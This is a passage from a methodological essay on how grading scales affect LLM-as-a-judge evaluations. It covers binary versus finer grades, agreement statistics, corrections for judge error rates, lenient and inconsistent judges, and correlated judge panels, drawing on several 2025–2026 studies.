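Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, report results that seem to strongly support using two grades rather than three. They had people write 2,593 rubric criteria for 101 research questions, and collected answers from AI research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. LLM judges and nine human experts marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between judge and experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and from 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit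 "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

However, they got the two-category grades by counting each "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", as the analyst does in the example, instead of asking the judges to grade again with two options. Their measure, macro F1, also depends on the number of categories. It is the average of the F1 scores for each category, which combine the share of the judge's labels that the experts confirm with the share of the experts' labels that the judge also assigns. A judge that assigned labels at random, in the experts' proportions, would score about one third with three categories and one half with two. Merging would therefore raise even a random judge's score by about 17 points, and the average rise in the study was about 18.5.

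The three agents scored 67.7, 66.4 and 56.6 percent with half credit for partial satisfaction, and 61.5, 59.7 and 48.7 percent without it. Removing half credit keeps the order the same and slightly widens the gaps. That doesn't settle which scheme distinguishes the agents better, because a wider gap is no easier to detect if the scores also vary more from task to task. Counting partial satisfaction as "not satisfied" removes the credit for partial merits, but it also removes the penalty for partial faults, since the criteria that describe faults carry negative weights.

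*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to show how merging grades affects real data. It tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user, either by bringing irrelevant memories into an answer or by telling users what fits their known beliefs. An LLM judge grades severity from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counts as a failure. A person graded 52 answers for the first fault and 50 for the second.

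| Fault | Exact agreement, five grades | Agreement, two grades | Weighted kappa, five grades | Kappa, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant memories | 54% | 79% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Flattering beliefs | 54% | 78% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

With two grades, weighted and ordinary kappa are the same number, so the last two columns are comparable. Agreement rises by about 25 points while kappa falls, much as the arithmetic predicts for graders whose readings correlate at about 0.8. (With some 50 answers per row, the size of the fall is uncertain.)

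The finer severity grades are useful here because the failure rate is close to 100 percent. On a single attempt at each prompt about beliefs, Gemini 3 Pro failed 95.5 percent of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast 98.5 percent and Grok 4 99 percent. The grades still separate bad answers from catastrophic ones, which Pulipaka and colleagues found were in the minority.

Measured agreement also depends on how an analyst merges the grades. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models go beyond what the user asked for, compares an LLM judge with the majority view of human raters on 45 answers. When the grades were fail, partial and pass, the judge matched the majority on 29 answers, or 64 percent. Agreement rises to 71 percent if partial counts as a fail. It rises further, to 87 percent, if partial counts as a pass, because most of the disagreements were between partial and pass. An evaluator could therefore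 report higher agreement by choosing the second rule, without improving the judge.

### When graders judge again on another scale

A better test is to have the same graders judge the same outputs on several scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) with 12 graduate students and six LLM judges. Each grader scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the three scales in random order.

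Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. They write the score that grader *j* gives item *i* as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is how far the item lies from it, βⱼ is the grader's leniency and εᵢⱼ is everything else. The intraclass correlation for a single grader is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

ICC = σ²_α / (σ²_α + σ²_β + σ²_ε).

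The intraclass correlation is 1 if all graders agree on the number for each item. A constant difference in leniency between graders lowers it but doesn't affect an ordinary correlation. For the average of *k* graders, the variance from differences in leniency and the residual variance are both divided by *k*, which makes panels look very reliable. The students' average had an intraclass correlation of 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, which corresponds to about 0.65 for one student.

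| Scale | Agreement between the human and LLM averages (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The study recommends a 0–5 scale, but it provides little evidence about coarse grades because both people and models could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The experiment changed the range of the numbers without controlling how fine the grades were. If fineness explained the differences, 0–10 should have come between 0–5 and 0–100, but it came last. With 150 items, each agreement figure also has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so the results can't distinguish 0–5 from 0–100.

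The best range varied by benchmark. On STS-B, where graders rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, 0–100 did best, with 0.928 against 0.905 for 0–5. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0–10 did best, with 0.570 against 0.517. A model's scores also changed with the range. Their average intraclass correlation across the three ranges was 0.96 on moral choices but 0.74 on MT-Bench, though some of this disagreement would appear between two runs on the same scale.

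The intraclass correlation can mislead evaluators who compare tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between people's and models' ratings was 10.2 percent of the range on STS-B and 10.0 percent on SummEval, a set of summaries, but the intraclass correlation was 0.905 on STS-B and only 0.582 on SummEval. An error of a given size lowers the correlation more when the items are close in quality, so the same judge can look much worse on a uniform set of outputs than on a varied one.

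In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity on four scales, and compared the results with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. Two scales had seven whole-number grades, running from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3. The other two were finer, running from 0 to 1 with two decimals and from 0 to 100. After conversion to a seven-point range, ratings on the finer scales differed from the human average by 0.44 points per sentence, and ratings on the seven-grade scales differed by 0.55.

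Rounding probably explains about half of this difference. The human averages are fractional, and a judge limited to whole numbers would miss them by about a quarter of a point even if it made no other error. Part of the rest comes from the scale centered on zero, on which judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Finer scales did no harm in this experiment, which is evidence against the idea that extra grades make a current model's ratings too noisy. The experiment didn't test pass-fail grading, since its coarsest scale had seven grades.

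Pulipaka and colleagues chose the five-point scale for PersistBench after testing scales of 5 to 10 points on 30 answers with three judges. All three judges gave the same grade 40 percent of the time with five points, 33 percent with seven and 13 percent with ten. Adding grades makes exact agreement less likely in itself, so a fairer measure is the spread of the judges' scores relative to the length of the scale. That spread was 0.073 with five points, 0.080 with seven and 0.088 with ten. Five is a sensible choice, but 30 answers are too few to show that it beats seven, and the researchers didn't test fewer than five points. For a separate test of whether assistants use helpful memories, they used three grades because they had trouble validating finer ones in a pilot.

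Other small experiments had mixed results. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) tested one judge on three scales and found correlations of −0.07 with three points, 0.22 with five and 0.01 with seven. This pattern looks more like chance than a property of five-point scales. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost no difference between five and seven points (0.263 and 0.254) on a subset of HealthBench. Its score was an average of the grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each grade, so it could be fractional on either scale.

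A judge may also distinguish fewer levels of quality than its scale has grades. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), Thonet and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 separated only about three levels of quality, with boundaries after 2 and after 5. The 2026 study therefore gave its own judge three grades, which is still one more than pass-fail offers. But an evaluator could just as well collect GPT-4's ten-point scores and merge them into three groups after seeing where the boundaries lay.

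In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 categories and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four categories did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to discriminate between cases. Results improved as the number of categories rose to about seven. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) recommend four to seven categories and warn that a scale with finer distinctions than people can make may add measurement error.

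This fits the diminishing returns in the mathematics and is hard to reconcile with the view that people are more reliable with two options. However, the participants were rating their own experiences. A grader who must decide whether a medical answer is safe needs expertise, which a finer scale won't provide.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, with a kappa of 0.64. On four criteria with ordered grades, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38 to 58 percent of the time but came within one step 85 to 93 percent of the time. The highest weighted kappa among these four was 0.72. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using these results to rank the formats, because the only yes-or-no criterion was also the only one about facts. They recommend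 two grades where there is a defensible threshold and ordered grades where differences of degree are meaningful.

Graders can disagree even when they have only two grades to choose from. On 931 yes-or-no criteria for research reports, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5 percent of judgments, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 28 percent of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, twice the rate for criteria about coverage and depth. The more lenient judge gave OpenAI's research agent 77 percent and the stricter one 62 percent for the same reports.

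Some of these experiments vary how clearly the instructions define the grades, though none measures clear thinking directly. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, explaining the grades and giving examples reduced the bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points but made almost no difference for sentiment ratings. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement rose by one to three points with two grades and by about three points with three grades. When they had an LLM expand the criteria instead, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. Having to write down what counts as a pass is probably good discipline, but anyone using five grades can define them with the same care.

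### Rebuilding a grade from yes-or-no criteria

Husain offers developers a way to track gradual progress. Instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, they can check an answer separately for each of five expected facts and report how many it contains.

In principle, yes-or-no questions can reproduce any scale. A five-point grade can be rebuilt from four questions, which ask whether the answer is at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. Questions in this form don't improve grading, because the grader still has to draw the disputed line between 3 and 4. Husain's version helps because it asks whether an answer contains a fact, which is easier to see.

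How much the sum says about overall quality depends on how the criteria are related. If one criterion keeps a share I of the information about average quality, and the results on any two criteria have a correlation of r, the average of n such criteria keeps

nI / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Suppose half the answers meet each criterion, and whether an answer meets it depends equally on the answer's overall quality and on something particular to that criterion. A single criterion then keeps 32 percent of the information about overall quality (I = 0.32), and results on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.33 (r = 0.33). Four criteria together keep 64 percent, as much as one error-free pass-fail grade. Ten keep 80 percent, and the share approaches 95 percent as more are added.

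Suppose the criteria overlap, for example because several of them are different wordings of "the answer mentions a specialist." If they share half of the particular part, r rises to 0.54. Ten criteria then keep 54 percent of the information, and adding more of the same kind can't raise the share above 59 percent. If all the criteria are equivalent, every answer gets either all the points or none, so the rubric is no more informative than a pass-fail grade.

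In HealthBench, an LLM grader checks each answer against yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. The score is the points an answer earns divided by the positive points available. Unequal weights make more totals possible but can also make the rubric coarser. If one criterion is worth 10 points and nine others are worth 1 each, the total behaves statistically like a count of about three equal criteria.

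OpenAI checked the grading against physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians gave 60,896 grades to 29,511 responses, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In 94 percent of cases, exactly two physicians graded the same response, so when they disagreed, there was usually no majority grade to treat as correct.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether more criteria make a rubric better at telling good answers from bad ones. It compared original answers with versions that contained hallucinations (invented facts). On HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties between the two versions (a correlation of −0.31). But the number of criteria had practically no correlation (0.01) with how well the totals separated original answers from altered ones. When the totals differed, the original scored higher somewhat less often on questions with more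 criteria. Separation improved with the first few criteria and then leveled off. A criterion unrelated to the invented fact can break a tie, but only at random.

A threshold can discard the detail that multiple criteria capture. *ClinConsensus* (2026) grades each medical case on 30 yes-or-no criteria, then gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. That is reasonable if an answer that meets nine is useless to a physician, but it hides any improvement from two criteria to nine.

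In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) replaced Likert questions about health answers with longer lists of yes-or-no questions, and reported that graders agreed more and worked faster. As the merging example shows, agreement alone doesn't establish that the lists are more informative. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) instead measured how close LLM judges came to expert scores when grading an answer in one go and when grading it piece by piece.

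In the piecewise "list of items" method, the grader makes a separate yes-or-no judgment about each element that an answer should contain, and the results are added up. On 48 biology questions with 1 to 22 such elements, the average distances from the experts' scores, as a share of the scale, were as follows.

| Judge | One grade from the full rubric | Sum of yes-or-no items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
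| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

The three smaller models did better with separate items, and the two larger ones did slightly better with the full rubric. Most of the differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many requirements at once. On a second biology benchmark, which scores attempts to order DNA on a scale from 0 to 6, all five models did better with a single grade.

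The other piecewise method, criteria decomposition, did worse. An LLM split each rubric into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, and an algorithm fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples. GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9 to 15.5 percent on essays graded from 1 to 6, and from 10.5 to 19.6 percent on HarmBench, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests. Each HarmBench score is the sum of three people's yes-or-no votes on whether the model complied. Compliance is nearly binary, so a weighted total of smaller criteria may have given middling scores to answers on which all three people agreed.

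These results are stronger evidence against automatic decomposition than against yes-or-no criteria. The fitted weights may have suited the synthetic examples better than the real ones, and all five judges are much weaker than current models. The best method also did not use pass-fail grades, and on the essays it was a single judgment on a scale with six defined grades.

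## Errors of LLM judges and how they combine with coarse grades

The percentages for information kept assume that a grader reads every output without error. LLM judges make two kinds of error. Random error makes a judge change its grade when it grades the same output again. Systematic error stays the same on every run, as when a judge is too lenient or prefers long answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge's reading of one output is

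reading = quality + b + e,

where b is the systematic error for that output and e is the random error, which averages zero over many runs. Suppose b varies from output to output with a standard deviation of 6 points, and e has a standard deviation of 8. A single reading then has a typical error of 10 points, because √(36 + 64) = 10. Averaging five runs reduces this to 7 points, but no number of runs will bring it below 6.

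If a judge scores every output too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one model's average score from another's, but it can still change the gap between the models' pass rates. For example, if the judge adds 4 points to every score and the pass mark is 60, every output that deserves at least 56 passes.

### Lenient judges of mathematical proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five AI models wrote for 272 university mathematics problems. Experts with doctoral-level training scored the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven LLM judges scored the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

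The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent, including 74.8 percent of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, with 72.2 percent, but it passed 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3 percent of the sound ones. Its pass rate looks accurate because the two kinds of mistake partly offset each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, still passed 38.0 percent of the flawed proofs.

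Leniency also varied by subject, so no single adjustment would correct a judge's scores across all subjects. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while DeepSeek-V3 scored complex analysis proofs 0.14 too low.

Gonzalez and colleagues then asked the judges for only a pass or fail, to check whether the six-step scale had confused them. The lenient judges remained lenient. This is evidence against the idea that having only two options makes a judge more careful, although the researchers report only the overall pattern, so a small improvement is possible. When allowed to write a critique, the judges often described a serious flaw and passed the proof anyway. Some of the error therefore seems to come from where the judge sets its cut-off rather than from how well it reads the proof.

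LLM judges' errors also depend on what they have to grade. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that LLM judges recognized more than 96 percent of valid outputs but fewer than 25 percent of invalid ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were unreliable at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and more reliable on overt harms such as violence.

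### When finer grades stop helping

Rounding a score to steps of width d changes it by at most d/2. If all errors between −d/2 and d/2 are equally likely, their variance is the average squared error, which is d²/12. The table applies this formula to a judge whose scores for the same output have a standard deviation of 8 points, or a variance of 64.

| Width of step | Variance added by rounding | Increase in error variance | Error variance, one run | Error variance, average of two runs |
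|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.1% | 64.1 | 32.0 |
| 5 points | 2.1 | 3% | 66.1 | 33.0 |
| 10 points | 8.3 | 13% | 72.3 | 36.2 |
| 20 points | 33.3 | 52% | 97.3 | 48.7 |

Going from 10-point to 1-point steps barely improves this judge. A second run helps far more, and even two runs with 20-point steps are more precise than one run with 1-point steps. (The table leaves out systematic error, which neither remedy reduces.)

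Coarse steps matter less when the evaluator is comparing two models' average scores, because the outputs already vary in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, it contributes 225 to the variance of the scores and the judge's random error contributes 64, for a total of 289. Steps of 20 points add 12 percent to that total, and steps of 10 points add 3 percent. If new tasks are available, money is also better spent on them than on a second grading run, because grading twice as many outputs halves the variance of the average, while grading each output twice lowers it by only 11 percent.

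The formula d²/12 works well as long as the step is no wider than about two and a half times the standard deviation of the random error. The 20-point steps in the table are just within that limit. If a more consistent judge's scores vary by only 2 points and are rounded to the nearest multiple of 20, an output that it scores at about 64 becomes a 60 on practically every run. Rounding has then replaced a random error of about 2 points with a systematic error of about 4, which averaging over runs can't remove. The judge also looks almost perfectly reliable, because its grade almost never changes.

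The formula also overstates how much information rounding loses when the judge already gives only round numbers. In that case, most of the loss happens before the evaluator rounds anything, as with Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's judge that almost always gave one of three values.

Finally, the calculation covers only the rounding of saved scores, not grades that a judge gives directly on a coarse scale. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when asked for a rating from 1 to 5 than when asked for "true" or "false". They traced the judgments of three families of open models to a shared set of components in the middle and later layers. Disabling those components destroyed the models' ability to judge but, in some of the models, left factual knowledge intact.

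### Recovering detail from a noisy pass-fail judge

Random error can make pass-fail grades more informative if the evaluator runs the judge many times. Suppose the judge with a standard deviation of 8 points passes an output whenever its reading exceeds 60.

| Judge's average reading of the output | Chance of a pass on one run | Expected passes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | practically 0% | 0 |
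| 40 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 52 | 16% | 3 |
| 64 | 69% | 14 |
| 80 | 99.4% | 19.9 |

A single run will often give the outputs at 52 and 64 the same grade, but 20 runs will almost always separate them. Near the cut-off, the share of passes in 20 runs estimates the judge's average reading with a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for 20 scores on the full scale. The full-scale variance is again 64 percent of the pass-fail variance. Noise between runs preserves information that rounding would otherwise remove, and audio engineers add a little noise to a recording before rounding it for much the same reason.

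Reruns recover nothing far from the cut-off, where the outputs at 20 and 40 fail every time. They also recover nothing from a judge that always gives the same verdict. Many evaluators come close to this by setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, as Gonzalez and colleagues did. The evaluator also has to keep the share of passes, because a majority vote over the 20 runs reduces it to pass or fail again. (The probabilities a judge assigns to "pass" and "fail" may supply similar detail in a single run.)

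### Why a judge's pass rate is biased

Two rates describe the accuracy of a pass-fail judge that looks for policy violations. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's outputs are violations, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. In 10,000 outputs, the judge will flag 180 of the 200 violations and 294 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs. The reported violation rate is 4.7 percent, more than twice the true rate, and most of the flags are wrong.

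If v is the true violation rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the judge flags a share

p = Se × v + (1 − Sp)(1 − v).

Solving for v gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for tests that screen people for disease:

v = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In this example, the formula gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 0.02. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges. It covers both random and systematic mistakes because it depends only on how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

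This judge reports too many violations when the true rate is below 23 percent and too few when it is above, because its two kinds of error cancel out only at that rate. The reported difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If a developer halves the violation rate from 4 to 2 percent, the reported rate falls only from 6.5 to 4.7 percent. The difference would shrink more with a judge that accepts 96 percent of valid outputs and catches only 25 percent of invalid ones. A model with 80 percent valid outputs would score 92 percent and one with 60 percent would score 88, reducing a 20-point gap to 4 points.

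Misclassification also makes the estimated rate less precise. At a true rate of 2 percent, an evaluator who uses this judge needs about three times as many outputs for the same precision as one with a perfect judge, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. This loss adds to any information the cut-off discards.

If the judge's error rates differ between two models, the reported ranking can be wrong. Suppose both models have a true violation rate of 2 percent, but one model's style causes more false positives and lowers the judge's specificity to 0.95. That model's reported rate will be 6.7 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for the other.

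### Uncertainty in the error rates

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the uncertainty in these estimates carries over. If the judge grades n outputs, and the hand-checked sample contains m₁ true violations and m₀ acceptable outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

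[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + v² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, which costs little. The other two shrink only when people check more verdicts. For the judge above, with n = 10,000, m₀ = 200 and m₁ = 50, the corrected rate of 2 percent has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a rate of zero. About 96 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. When violations are rare, people should therefore spend most of their time checking acceptable outputs.

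It might be better for people to estimate the violation rate directly. If they checked 250 randomly chosen outputs and counted the violations, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge's estimate, corrected for its errors, is more precise than a direct count with the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can grade unlimited outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85 percent, and 85 percent is enough only when the true rate is near one half. At 95 percent, the corrected estimate is more precise for true rates between 6 and 94 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

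A second method combines the human count with the judge's verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

estimate = H + λ(p_all − p_checked),

where H is the violation rate that people found in their sample, p_checked is the judge's rate on that sample, and p_all is the judge's rate on all outputs. The evaluator chooses the weight λ to minimize the variance. In the example with 250 randomly chosen outputs, this lowers the standard error from 0.9 to about 0.7 points. However, Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this kind become biased if violations are more or less common in the hand-checked sample than in the outputs under test. The Rogan-Gladen correction tolerates such a difference as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. In principle, an evaluator can also measure those rates once and reuse them for other models.

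With coarse grades, a judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to another, because the judge makes most of its random mistakes near the cut-off. If the pass mark is 60 and the judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 8, it fails an output whose true score is 40 more than 99 percent of the time, but one whose true score is 56 only 69 percent of the time. As developers remove the worst failures, the remaining ones lie closer to the cut-off, and the judge catches a smaller share of them even though it hasn't changed. Using error rates measured on an older model to correct the newer model's results would then make the newer model look safer than it is.

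The correction can break down when the judge finds few positives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to find similar items among 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers. On a hand-checked sample, the judge correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the judge calls fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs similar, which is its false alarm rate on that sample, and the researchers set such results to zero. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 1 to 9 percent, so they also resampled the papers and both error rates 10,000 times to include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals.

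*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether titles recommended by language models belonged to a catalog. For MovieLens, a film dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study therefore used the uncorrected rates as its main result. It also reports that human labelers could see the judge's verdict on their form, which may have biased them toward agreeing with it. Hiding the verdict avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

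Lee and colleagues extend the correction to scales with more than two grades, but the amount of checking needed rises steeply with the number of grades. For each correct grade, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge assigns each of the other grades instead. That means estimating two error rates for pass-fail and 20 for a five-point scale.

### Modeling leniency directly

An ordinal model needs far fewer numbers because it describes a judge's leniency as a shift along the underlying score. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models an answer's expected position on that score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the grader and an effect for the model that wrote the answer. An analyst can add a term for the answer's length, or a term for each combination of grader and model to show whether a judge favors answers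 from its own model family. A single analysis then estimates which model is better and how lenient each grader is, with uncertainty for both.

In one example, human and LLM graders agree less often than chance would predict. Subtracting each grader's average leniency raises agreement substantially, because the graders ranked the answers similarly and differed mainly in strictness, which an ordinary agreement score can't show.

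All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how lenient real judges are. The proofs in QEDBench suggest that a single leniency term per judge would be too simple, since a judge can be lenient in combinatorics and severe in complex analysis. The analyst would need a separate term for each subject, and enough human grades in each subject to estimate it. Without human grades, the model can show that one judge is stricter than another but not which one is right.

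### Many rules in one verdict

Evaluators sometimes reduce compliance with a long list of rules to a single pass or fail. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges give different verdicts when they check the rules together than when they check them one at a time. In one case, an AI model told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but no major violation when it was given all 57 rules, including that one.

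The inconsistent judgments were almost always too lenient, and every judge tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A developer who adds rules to a list may therefore see the pass rate rise because the judge has become less sensitive.

Checking each rule separately also lets false alarms add up. If a judge has a specificity of 0.99 on each of 57 rules and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 44 percent of fully compliant answers for at least one violation. When a judge's verdicts conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which one is wrong, although the stricter verdict looks right in the cases that Liao and colleagues describe. Finding out which is wrong takes human labels for each requirement. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide such labels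 ("yes", "partial" or "no") in MCJudgeBench, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints. They measure a judge's correctness separately from how stable its verdicts are when the prompt is reworded.

### False alarms in a deployed system

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses LLM judges that each check for one kind of failure, such as unsafe advice, excessive praise or cut-off text, and answer pass or fail. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the flags. A second LLM did not confirm 94 percent of 140,000 flags from six months of use. A vendor's upgrade of the underlying model once lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

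The team required several runs of the same judge to agree before flagging an output, chose a suitable model for each judge, and rewrote the instructions so that only clear or pervasive faults counted as failures. They tested 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic cases before and after these changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that people confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

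Precision was low at the start because real failures were rare. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts, and 7.6 percent of these were false alarms, for a specificity of about 0.92. Even with a specificity of 0.99, they would have raised about 520 false alarms, many times the number of confirmed failures.

Requiring agreement between runs helps only against random errors. If each run independently raised a false alarm 3 percent of the time, three runs would all do so about three times in 100,000. But a judge that consistently misreads its instructions will make the same mistake on every run. The rule also lowers sensitivity, since a judge that catches 90 percent of violations on one run would catch only 73 percent if three independent runs had to agree.

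Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Their results show, however, that repetition wasn't always necessary. The judge for reading level flagged 11.3 percent of cases before the changes and none afterward with a single run, so the different model and new instructions must account for the entire drop.

The figures probably overstate the new system's performance somewhat. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. The new judges caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures, but the team had designed those cases to be unmistakable. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the judges now miss, and instructions that excuse borderline faults will probably make them miss more. That may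 be a good tradeoff for a queue that helps staff decide what to fix, but Rohlfs and colleagues say it would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful messages as they appear.

*Beyond Consensus* recommends nearly the opposite rule, a minority veto, in which a few negative verdicts are enough to reject an output. Both rules make sense, because MagicSchool's judges flagged too much and the judges in *Beyond Consensus* accepted too much. An evaluator has to know which way the judges tend to err before choosing how to combine their votes.

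### Panels whose members make the same mistakes

Using different models as judges should also reduce systematic error if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven companies on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

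The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. By the formula for overlapping rubric criteria, with I set to 1 for each judge, nine judges carry as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry only as much as 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best.

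Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 barely changed the average correlation and moved the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so random error played a small part in these results.

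Many of the questions are ambiguous, so some of the shared mistakes may not be real mistakes. When nine models agree on a less popular reading, that counts as nine errors. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The tasks all have short fixed answers, and Kohli notes that correlations may differ when judges grade long texts or code.

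A unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. The vote split is still worth keeping, because accuracy fell to 63.1 percent on questions where at least one judge disagreed. An evaluator with a limited budget for human checking could start with those questions.

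## Pairwise comparison and continuous scores tested against single grades

A judge that passes too many answers is usually lenient toward both answers in a pair, so its leniency matters less when it only has to pick the better one. A pairwise verdict is as binary as a pass-fail grade, but its cut-off is a difference of zero between the two answers' underlying scores. When two models are closely matched, zero lies near the middle of the distribution of score differences, where a cut-off loses the least information. The evaluator doesn't have to search for this cut-off or move it as both models improve. Both answers also respond to the same prompt, so a hard prompt lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

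### The information in one comparison

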